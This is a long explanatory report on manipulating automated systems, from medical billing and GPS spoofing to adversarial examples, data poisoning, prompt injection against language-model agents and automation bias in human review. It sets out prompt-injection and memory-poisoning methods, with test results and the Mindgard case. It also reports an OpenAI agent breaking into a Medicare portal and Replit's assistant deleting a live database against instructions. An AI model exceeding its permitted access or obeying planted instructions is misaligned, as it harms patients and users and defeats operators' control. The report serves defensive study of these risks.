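Profit was Sarao's motive, and it is also the most likely motive for manipulating medical software. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) discusses the risk of fraud in medicine. American insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and some providers already choose codes that bring in more money than the case justifies, a practice called upcoding. If an insurer pays $150 for a routine visit and $220 for a complex one, a clinic that bills 20 routine visits a day as complex gains $350,000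 over 250 working days.

In their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they pay. Anyone who could influence the algorithm's results unnoticed could then influence the payments. Insurers could benefit from this as well as doctors, since an insurer gains if the software misses an illness. If regulators approved medicines based on improvement that software detected in patients' scans, a drug company could also gain by influencing the software's results.

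Some combinations of words or codes in a claim may produce an unusually high payment even though each one is true. A clinic that discovers such a combination by trial and error is exploiting the algorithm much as an attacker would, but an auditor who checked each code against the patient's record would find nothing false.

People who gain from interfering with satellite navigation usually have no interest in airliners. IATA describes armed forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference. In *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory ties much of the Russian interference to the war in Ukraine, though he thinks interference from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive. Altering a road sign brings no one an obvious profit, which may be why so much of the evidence on altered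 signs comes from researchers.

Penalties reduce the gain only if regulators catch enough offenders. Sarao had to give up $12.9 million in profits and pay a fine of twice that amount. If a trader on those terms makes a profit G and has a probability p of being caught, he keeps G with probability 1 − p and has a net loss of 2G with probability p. Spoofing is therefore profitable on average if p is below one third. The threat of prison lowers that threshold, but it rises when offenders can't pay the full penalty. The court had frozen only about $7 million of Sarao's money, less than a fifth of what he owed.

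### Laboratory attacks and ordinary fraud

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) wrote that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by small, carefully designed changes, had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". The results on commercial cars support this view. An attacker outside the laboratory doesn't know the model, can't control the light or the viewing angle, and often has an easier way to achieve the same thing. For example, removing a stop sign hides it from every car, and a dishonest clinic can bill for a test it never performed.

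Deliberate manipulation of inputs is common. Airlines encounter it daily, and Sarao manipulated markets for years before regulators stopped him. Most of this manipulation is crude because crude methods still work.

There are two reasons to expect the more refined methods to spread. First, blocking simple fraud makes them worth the effort. An insurer can compare an X-ray with earlier ones to catch a clinic that submits another patient's image, because X-rays are nearly as individual as fingerprints, but an altered image of the right patient would pass that check. Second, medical images are highly standardised, so an alteration doesn't have to keep working as light and angle change, as it would on a road sign.

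The other reason is that a successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake. Specialists often disagree about borderline scans, so an auditor who found that the software had misread one would have little reason to suspect tampering. In medicine, the absence of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it is on the roads, where investigators can examine the sign.

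### Training and proof

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* sorts defences against adversarial inputs into changes to the data, changes to the model, and extra models that detect suspicious inputs. The best-known change to the model is adversarial training, which trains the model on the hardest version of each example. It minimises the average, over all examples, of the largest error that any change within the allowed bound could cause, rather than the average error on the unaltered examples.

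Training a model to resist small changes to its inputs can reduce its accuracy, as a linear example shows. A model that combines 10,000 weak clues can be very accurate, but small changes to all of them can shift its score by 1.0. If it used only 100 of those clues, with the same weights, the largest shift would be 0.01, but the model would lose whatever information the other 9,900 contained. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained a network in this way on small photographs. It classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for an ordinary network. Under a strong attack, it classified 45.8 per cent correctly, while the ordinary network got almost all of them wrong. Later methods have done better, though some loss of accuracy is still common. In a hospital, that loss would affect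 every patient, including the great majority whose scans nobody has altered.

Adversarial training also takes more computation, roughly eleven times as much if finding the hardest version of each example takes ten extra passes through the model. It doesn't guarantee protection, because an attacker may find a worse input than the ones the developers used.

A certified bound does give a guarantee. In the linear example, changing each pixel by up to 0.01 can't shift the score by more than 1.0, so it can't flip any answer whose score is further than that from the boundary. These are the answers with more than 73 per cent confidence. The others may still be right, but the bound doesn't rule out manipulation, so somebody has to check them.

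For large networks, engineers can guarantee correct answers only against small changes to the input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified the correct answer for 49 per cent of photographs in a standard test, against changes with a total size below 0.5. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Their method classifies many noisy copies of a picture and chooses the most common answer, so each decision needs much more computing. Changing just 100 colour values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) has a size of 10, 20 times the limit, so a guarantee like this gives no protection against a sticker.

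### Independent checks and shared weaknesses

Engineers usually guard against an unreliable sensor by installing three and following the majority. If each fails independently once in 1,000 hours, at least two fail in the same hour, leaving no working majority, about 3 times in a million hours. But suppose 1 failure in 100 has a cause that affects all three, such as ice or a fault in shared software. Then all three fail together 10 times in a million hours, more than three times as often as two or more would fail independently.

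An attacker can always choose an error that affects all the redundant sensors at once. Three GPS receivers from different manufacturers will all accept the same counterfeit signal, agree with each other and outvote a correct reading from another instrument. Receivers that also use European, Russian or Chinese satellites are harder to spoof, but IATA cautions that they cost more and that airlines should evaluate how well they withstand interference across the whole range of frequencies.

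Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that developers of medical imaging software often started from one of a few publicly available networks. A second model brought in to check the first may therefore make the same mistake on the same altered image.

A useful check has to depend on something the attacker doesn't control. An inertial navigation system calculates position from the aircraft's accelerations, without radio signals. But its error grows by very roughly a mile for every hour of flight, so after five hours it can't be used to detect a false position that is only three miles off. Some aircraft also use GPS to correct the inertial position, so a false GPS signal can corrupt the backup too. IATA therefore recommends that crews also check their position against ground beacons, controllers' radar and the view from the window. The United States had begun closing some of those beacons,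 which cost money to maintain, because satellites seemed to have made them unnecessary.

A driverless car with cameras, radar and laser scanners depends mostly on its cameras to read road signs, because radar can't read the face of a sign and laser scanners barely can. A map of known signs provides an independent check, but a car that always relied on the map would ignore temporary signs at roadworks.

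Two records can also contain the same false information. Doctronic's query to Surescripts would detect a label that a patient had altered at home, but not a forged prescription that a pharmacy had already filled, because the label and the pharmacy record would both contain the forged details.

For a trading program, an independent check might mean waiting for a second news agency to confirm a report, which would have prevented losses in April 2013. But when the news is true, a firm that waits sells after its competitors have pushed the price down, so few firms would wait unless the others did.

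### Signatures and records of origin

Authentication lets a receiver verify who sent a message. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have sent authentication codes with their free navigation service. Suitable receivers can use these codes to reject forged navigation data. The codes don't show whether the data came straight from the satellite, so retransmitted signals can still mislead a receiver. Airlines have to buy or upgrade receivers before they benefit.

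Authentication doesn't stop jamming either, and a receiver that rejects every false signal may be left with no position. That is still better than using a false one. According to IATA, crews usually notice jamming at once, whereas spoofing is harder to detect and therefore more dangerous.

In markets, authentication mainly helps investigators afterwards. Sarao's orders came from an identified customer, and the false tweet came from the news agency's real account, so a program that verified the sender would have accepted both. Exchanges can look for traders who cancel nearly all their orders, but honest trading firms also cancel most of theirs as prices change, so investigators need evidence of intent. In Sarao's case, they had emails to programmers in which he discussed his spoofing.

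For training data, the equivalent is a record of where each document came from. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* separates stable sources from vulnerable ones, and shows that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed's collections of research papers and abstracts. With such records, developers can leave out vulnerable sources, or find and remove a bad one later. Removing a source doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it, so they may have to retrain the model. Leaving out the open web removes most of their text, including patients' descriptions of symptoms in ordinary language.

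Developers can also check what the model writes. Alber and colleagues compared medical statements in a model's answers with a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments. This caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, but their overall score implies that about one warning in five was false. A new treatment would also trigger a warning until somebody added it to the database, which itself needs protection from tampering.

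## Errors and planted instructions in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a model connected to tools, such as a calendar, a patient database or a payment system, so that its output carries out actions. Poisoned training text changes what a language model has learned, but text that it reads during use can also change what it does next, which matters more when the model is an agent. Outsiders can plant instructions in the text an agent reads, and agents also cause harm without any interference.

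### From text to action

A language model continues a text one word or part of a word at a time. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside an ordinary program, often called a framework. The program gives the model the user's request, a description of each tool and any stored notes, all as text. If the model's output names a tool in the agreed format, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

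Suppose a clinic manager tells an agent to clear Dr Patel's Thursday. The agent checks the calendar and finds nine appointments. The manager may want to cancel them, move them to another day or just keep new patients from booking. A receptionist would probably ask which. An agent that guesses can, within seconds, cancel all nine and email the patients, including one who needs a blood test before the next dose of a medicine.

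A classifier such as Epic's sepsis model has a few possible outputs, and developers can measure how often each one is wrong. An agent can produce any sequence of actions that its tools accept. It also chooses what to read next, so an early mistake can affect the information it uses for later choices. The most harm it can do depends largely on its tools. For example, an agent that can read a calendar but not change it can't cancel appointments.

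The framework affects the results too. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same security tests on eight models in three frameworks. Each framework's average score was between 50.4 and 52.3 out of 100, but individual models varied more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 in the OpenClaw framework and 43.8 in Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 in OpenClaw and 71.7 in Hermes. A hospital that buys an agent therefore needs test results for the agent's model and framework together, and new results if the supplier changes either.

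### How errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never repaired, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Agents can repair some of their errors, for example by trying other words when a search finds nothing. If an agent makes an error in 1 per cent of steps and corrects four errors in five, 0.2 per cent of steps leave a lasting error. The chance of completing 50 steps without a lasting error then rises from about 60 per cent (0.99^50) to about 90 per cent (0.998^50). But an agent can't take back an email to the wrong patient, and it may never detect that it copied the wrong date from a record, because the date looks plausible at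 every later step.

Errors also cluster, so an agent's reliability per step does not determine how many tasks it completes without error. Suppose each task has 50 steps and the agent gets 99 per cent of all steps right. If all its errors come from misinterpreting 1 task in 100 from the start and getting every step of it wrong, 99 per cent of tasks are free of errors. At the other extreme, if no task contains more than one error, only 50 per cent are.

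One error can make later ones more likely, because it stays in the text the model continues from. This doesn't change the chance of completing a task without error, but it means a task with one error tends to contain several. The later errors agree with the first, so a person who checks the agent's work for consistency may find nothing wrong.

If 48 of an agent's 50 steps read data or write drafts and the other two send payments, an operator can get most of the benefit of checking every step by checking only the two payments. The operator has to check them against the original invoice, because the agent's summary may contain an error from one of the other 48 steps.

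### Unsafe outcomes without an attacker

*AgentCanary* contains 496 tasks, of which 55 involve no attacker. In these, a user makes an honest request that is ambiguous, urgent or hard to reverse, and the researchers set up the files or accounts so that an obvious shortcut does damage. The settings include email, calendars, databases, computer administration and social media. A safe agent would check the situation first, then do only what the user clearly meant, ask the user, or refuse the destructive part.

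The agents used working tools in an isolated environment, so the researchers could record which files or accounts had changed as well as what the agents wrote. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, scored every run from 0 to 1 for how well the agent had avoided harm. The researchers counted scores of 0.5 or less as unsafe.

Of twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of unsafe outcomes, at 20.0 per cent of the 55 tasks, and GLM-4.7-Flash, a lightweight model, had the highest, at 61.8 per cent. Nine models had unsafe outcomes in more than a third of the tasks.

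The researchers built every task around a decision they expected to be dangerous, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. If, for example, 1 request in 200 involved such a decision and an agent handled a fifth of those badly, it would cause harm in 1 request in 1,000. The 55 tasks come from office work and computing rather than prescribing, driving or trading, but those sectors share the problem that people leave out things they consider obvious.

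The ranking of the models is less certain than the decimals in their failure rates suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 11 tasks, which is consistent with a true failure rate of about 12 to 32 per cent. It was also the judge, and it may have favoured its own way of working. The researchers chose it as the judge because, in a small pilot, its verdicts were the most stable and the closest to people's. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best current agents probably fail less often.

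### Measuring reliability

A failure rate from one attempt at each task doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose two agents both succeed 80 per cent of the time. The first always solves the same eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two. The second solves each task on four attempts out of five. An operator can keep the first agent away from the two tasks it fails, but can't predict when the second will fail.

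Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and they average the results over all tasks. The first agent gets the maximum of 1, because p is always 1 or 0. The second gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task gets 0.

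They treat reliability as having four dimensions, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure these with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What it describes | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts turn out alike | Success, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money |
| Robustness | Whether success survives changed conditions | Success with and without faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded requests |
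| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence reveals when it will fail | Confidence and actual success, in three ways |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks a rule | Share of tasks without a violation, and severity of the violations |

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks and ran every task five times. The first set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web research and work with files. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

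Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, despite large gains in accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each attempt but in a different order. Most coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many succeeded less often when the same request was reworded. A medical agent with this weakness could give two patients with the same complaint different answers because they phrased it differently.

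The agents' confidence now matches their average success rate more closely. On GAIA, however, some of the newest models are worse than older ones at assigning lower confidence to the tasks they fail. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which tasks to check.

The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, so an agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1 task out of 100 still scores 0.99. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall score and recommend making it a separate requirement for agents.

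Measures of reliability such as consistency would add little if agents were almost perfectly accurate, since an agent that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time can't have a consistency score below 0.996. But agents are far from that level on difficult tasks, and even there the accuracy score wouldn't show whether the remaining failures were harmless or fatal. A stronger objection is that the evidence is limited. Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks, with one framework for each, and relied on a language model to judge violations. Their results support the claim that accuracy and reliability have improved at different rates in these tests, but don't provide a failure rate for agents used by a hospital or a broker.

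They also argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. A programmer who reads code before running it can use an assistant that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks, but the same assistant would be unacceptable if its output took effect without review. In two of the incidents they list, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

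### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password.

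The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. The company recorded the incident internally in August, after a review of billions of past runs, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

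Since this agent lacked the usual safeguards, the case is weak evidence of how often released agents would do the same. It is better evidence of how an ordinary task can lead to a break-in. More data would help the agent reach its goal, and neither its training nor the portal's software stopped it from taking data it had no permission to use. OpenAI did not record the breach for almost two months, and a company can't correct an agent's behaviour until somebody discovers it.

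### Instructions and data in one channel

The text an agent works from may include the developer's rules, the user's request and a web page by a stranger. Frameworks mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers and everything between them reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model has to infer, sometimes wrongly, which sentences to obey.

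In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The attack is direct when the user supplies the text, and indirect when the user is honest and the text comes from a third party, for example in an email, a document or a web page.

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A well-designed program that looks up a patient sends the database a fixed command and, separately, the patient's name, so the database treats even a name that contains a command as only a name. Language models can't inherently make this distinction, as Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told MedCity News for its article *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*. Developers can't simply train models to ignore everything in a document that resembles an instruction. A discharge letter may tell a patient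 to stop taking ibuprofen, and an agent that manages the patient's medicines should take that into account.

Two studies published in 2025 tested the effect of planted instructions on models in medical use. Clusmann and colleagues, in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, made 594 attempts to mislead four models that interpret medical images, including images of cancer. All four were susceptible, and the researchers could make the planted text hard for people to notice. A study in JAMA Network Open, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three models. With planted instructions, the models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations.

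Models have since become better at resisting planted text, at least in some settings. Li and colleagues measured how often twelve agents produced unsafe outcomes when the harmful influence came from different places. The first figure in this table is the average of their twelve results for the tasks without an attacker:

| Source of the harmful influence | Average share of unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
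| No attacker, but a risky or ambiguous request | 41% |
| Planted text in emails, web pages, files and similar material | 9% |
| Planted entries in the agent's stored memory | 42% |
| An add-on tool with hidden harmful code | 62% |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't show which danger is most common in practice. But it shows that an agent can resist most planted text in emails and still mishandle an honest request. A supplier that reports only its agent's resistance to attacks leaves out a large part of the risk.

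Stored memory is harder to defend, probably because its contents usually do come from the user. An agent is therefore normally right to treat a saved preference as the user's wish. If someone has planted a false preference, the harm may follow weeks later, when the user makes an innocent request that gives the agent no reason for suspicion. Results here ranged from 3.8 per cent unsafe outcomes for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash.

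Even the low figure for emails and web pages calls for caution. When the researchers changed the wording around the planted instructions, one model's rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 0.6 to 24.9 per cent, so a test with known wordings gives limited assurance about new ones. An attacker can also use the same text against many agents. If 1,000 agents read a web page with planted instructions and each has a 0.6 per cent chance of following them, about six will do so.

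Li and colleagues also report that many agents avoided harm without showing any sign that they had recognised the attack. In tests with planted text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for safe outcomes but below 25 for awareness. The researchers call this brittle because a small change might make the outcome unsafe. That is plausible, but an agent that treats planted instructions as mere text and finishes its task has done what the user wanted. The low awareness score matters more to the operator, who gets no warning of the attack.

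### The Mindgard test and Doctronic's reply

In March 2026 Mindgard published a test of a chatbot made by Doctronic, the company that renews prescriptions in Utah. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the researchers gave the public chatbot false regulatory updates. The chatbot then gave the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin as three times what is usual for most adults, repeated false claims about vaccines, and described methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Mindgard had reported the problem in January, and said that Doctronic's support system twice marked it as resolved while the flaws remained.

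Doctronic replied that the researchers had tested the wrong system. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News that the software used in Utah takes the list of medications from the patient's records, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, checks doses against outside clinical databases and sends unusual cases to a physician. He accepted that people can get a chatbot to produce unsafe text, but said that "text doesn't authorize a prescription". He told Axios that all of Doctronic's programs exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, whatever a conversation or generated note contains.

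If that description is accurate, no conversation could lead the Utah system to issue a triple dose of OxyContin, the most alarming part of the finding, because the drug isn't on its list and the system can't change a dose. The manipulation also lasted only for the researchers' own session, so it could not have changed other patients' advice. Garraghan said Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a different version of the chatbot existed. Both companies have an interest in the dispute, since Mindgard sells tools for testing AI systems and Doctronic wants to extend its pilot.

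The reply covers clinical notes less completely. Outside the Utah pilot, Doctronic's chatbot can summarize the conversation for a doctor, who reviews every prescription before it takes effect. SC Media reported that the researchers got an altered dose into such a note, which the system could then pass to a clinician for approval. The ban on controlled drugs would stop OxyContin at that point too, but it doesn't cover a wrong dose of a permitted drug. The doctor might catch the mistake, but the review protects patients less if the doctor relies on the altered note.

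Limits on the drug and dose also don't show whether a renewal is still appropriate, which depends partly on what the patient reports. Pavelle doubted that there was a large black market for statins, and few people would go to much trouble to get extra cholesterol tablets, but a patient who wants to avoid a clinic visit has a reason to leave out a new symptom. This takes no technical skill, and the system would renew the right drug at the old dose for a patient who should no longer take it. That could be dangerous with a blood thinner, which the Utah list includes.

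Unsafe text can also do harm without any prescription, since a patient with tablets at home could follow a chatbot's advice to take three times as many. In Mindgard's test, the people who received the false advice had induced it themselves, so direct injection poses little risk to other patients. The risk would be larger if a third party could plant the text in something a patient uploads, such as a letter or leaflet. Mindgard's published result doesn't show that this would work on Doctronic's chatbot.

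The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) calls the difference between the two systems reassuring but not conclusive. It also reports that, according to data Doctronic gave Utah's regulators, the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. That result measures medical judgement on honest cases, so it doesn't show how the AI handles manipulated ones. Urgent care also differs from renewing a long-standing prescription. Better evidence would come from outside testers who tried to manipulate the actual renewal system and its notes, then published how many unsafe renewals got through.

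### Fixed rules outside the model

Doctronic's reply relies on the sound design principle that fixed code outside the model should decide what the system may do. The model can propose an action, but a conventional program checks it against rules that no conversation can change.

Suppose the model in a prescription renewal system can send the program only the number of an existing prescription and one of the words "renew", "refer" and "refuse". The program looks up the drug and dose in the pharmacy record. It checks that the drug is on the permitted list, that no newer prescription exists and that the refill isn't too early. Then it either renews the old prescription unchanged or passes the case to a doctor. The model can't enter a dose, so it can't triple one. If a patient has four prescriptions for drugs on the list, the worst possible result is the renewal of four prescriptions that a doctor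 once considered right.

The same rules work whether a proposal results from an error or a planted instruction, because the program checks only the proposal, not the model's reason for making it. A broker can have code reject any order above a certain size or for a share outside an approved list. A hospital can limit an agent that summarises letters to one patient's record at a time, so that planted text in a letter can't expose other patients' records. Replit's assistant could not have deleted the database if its account had lacked permission to do so. Its user had only told it not to, an instruction the model could fail to follow.

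Filters that look for suspicious text have proved unreliable as the only defence. Add-on defences that block suspicious actions also help only a little. Li and colleagues tested three of them on five models. Two typically raised the overall security score by 2 to 8 points out of 100, and the third made little difference. One of the defences cut the rate of unsafe outcomes that planted text caused in GLM-5 from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 96.1 to 85.1 per cent. For a clinic with few attackers and many patients, the lost tasks could outweigh the gain in security.

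Doctronic also uses a second AI layer, which it calls a guardian, to monitor conversations for risky behaviour and medical emergencies. But the guardian reads the same conversation as the main model, so text that misleads one may well mislead the other, as one counterfeit signal can mislead several GPS receivers. A fixed list of drugs doesn't have this weakness, though it can't detect an emergency that nobody wrote a rule for.

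Fixed rules suit narrow tasks best. A renewal needs only a few kinds of action, which a designer can list in full. A research agent may need to open websites and run programs that nobody can list in advance, so strict rules would prevent much of its useful work. Designers can still separate reading from acting, for instance by blocking an agent that has read outside web pages from making payments until a person approves the next one.

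The rules also have to be correct and cover every route to the action. The Medicare portal was conventional software too, and a flaw in it gave the agent access. A program that checks doses only on renewals won't catch a wrong dose in a note that the doctor then copies into a new prescription.

Even correct rules can permit a harmful action. Code can check that a drug is on the approved list and that the dose matches the patient's record, but not that a patient's new tiredness is a sign of internal bleeding. A cautious system refers such a patient to a doctor, but this works only if the model reports the symptom accurately or the doctor reads the original conversation.

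## Why human reviewers miss machine errors

Many automated systems pass hard cases to a person or need a person's approval for every decision. Designers often treat this review as the last safeguard, but reviewers also make mistakes, and how often they do depends heavily on how an organisation sets up the job.

Suppose a doctor approves prescription renewals. If the screen shows only the software's summary and a button marked "approve", the doctor can't notice a symptom that the summary leaves out. If 400 renewals arrive in an eight-hour day, the doctor has 72 seconds for each. Approving takes one click, but refusing may take a written reason and a call to the patient. If nobody then tells the doctor whether the refusal was right, or corrects the software, the software will make the same error again.

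Reviewers may let machine errors stand when disagreeing takes effort or puts them at risk. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Disagreeing can have much more serious consequences at work. Staff at naviHealth reportedly risked discipline if they strayed from the algorithm's projections. Doctors face a legal risk whether they agree or disagree. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding a right one.

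### How many errors a reviewer removes

If a system errs in 2 per cent of cases, it makes 200 wrong decisions in 10,000. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of them leaves 40 uncorrected, while one who catches 20 per cent leaves 160.

Reviewers also overrule decisions that were right. If the system's error rate is e, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and spoils a share f of the correct decisions, the final error rate is

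e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f.

If both reviewers spoil 1 per cent of the correct decisions, the first has a final error rate of about 1.4 per cent and the second 2.6 per cent, which is worse than having no reviewer. A very accurate system is even harder to improve. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors still adds more errors than they remove if they spoil more than about 1 correct decision in 1,250. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends testing both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. However, the formula counts all mistakes equally, and a needless referral to a doctor usually does far less harm than a wrong dose.

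A second reviewer who also catches 80 per cent, independently of the first, would reduce the 40 remaining errors to 8. But suppose 30 of the original 200 errors look right to every doctor, perhaps because the screen leaves out the relevant symptom. Each reviewer still catches 80 per cent overall, by finding 160 of the other 170. The second reviewer then finds only about 9 of the 40 errors the first one missed, and 31 remain.

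A second opinion is more useful when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five language models on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor still listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time. The researchers combined the lists with a formula, and mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models. No doctor saw a model's answer before responding, so the doctors could not copy its mistakes. The models were early ones such as GPT-4, so the percentages may differ for current models.

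### Accepting a wrong answer

In most workplaces, reviewers see the machine's answer first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that answer despite contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

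| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers overstate the damage from wrong suggestions, because correct ones probably raised the scores in the first column. The experiment also used no real AI system. Sánchez notes that wrong suggestions were far more common than in clinical use and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment is strong evidence that even experts can follow bad advice, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often they do so at work.

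Experience helps reviewers catch machine errors, and sometimes it seems to be enough. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, software wrongly marked harmless features of blood vessels in the brain as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the software and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without it.

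AI training may help less. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model on three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy switched to wrong AI advice less often than members of the public did (3.9 against 9.0 per cent), but they did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious will reject more good decisions as well as more bad ones.

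### Lapses of attention and ignored alarms

Reviewers can also miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. The readers' median sensitivity to cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that readers may take the absence of a mark to mean there is no cancer.

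Long periods of watching reduce attention further. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) concluded from earlier vigilance experiments that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on something that rarely changes. This limit applies to anyone supervising a car that nearly always drives well, such as the person behind the wheel in the Tempe crash, who was looking at a phone.

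An alarm spares people from watching continuously, but when most alarms are false it leads to alarm fatigue, in which people respond less and less because they receive so many alarms. In American primary care, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional one they received during the same visit.

Nurses can have good reason to ignore alarms when most of them are false. In the Michigan test, only 12 per cent of the alarms from Epic's sepsis model were right. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, a nurse spends about 42 minutes on average to find each real case (5 / 0.12), while other patients wait. Telling nurses to be more careful won't shorten that time the way a model with fewer false alarms would.

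### Taking back control of a car

A driver who notices an error still has to act on it. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) used a driving simulator to measure how quickly 26 drivers took back control after a non-urgent request. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

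At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 26. People would probably react faster in an emergency, so the longest times may exaggerate the danger. The times could also understate it, because a driver can grab the wheel before they understand the traffic. Bainbridge observed that operators of industrial plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A carmaker can't design for the median driver, because half of all drivers need longer.

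Electronic trading leaves no time for a handover, which is one reason the Bank of England doubts that people can supervise trading agents. Bainbridge had the same doubt about fast computers in general. If a computer decides faster than a person can follow and uses more information, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

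Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not automate. Because the machine does the routine work, operators also get less practice, and their skills fade. Yet they usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

She added that the people supervising automated plants in 1983 had learned their skills by running plants manually, which later generations would not have done. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely practise on the job.

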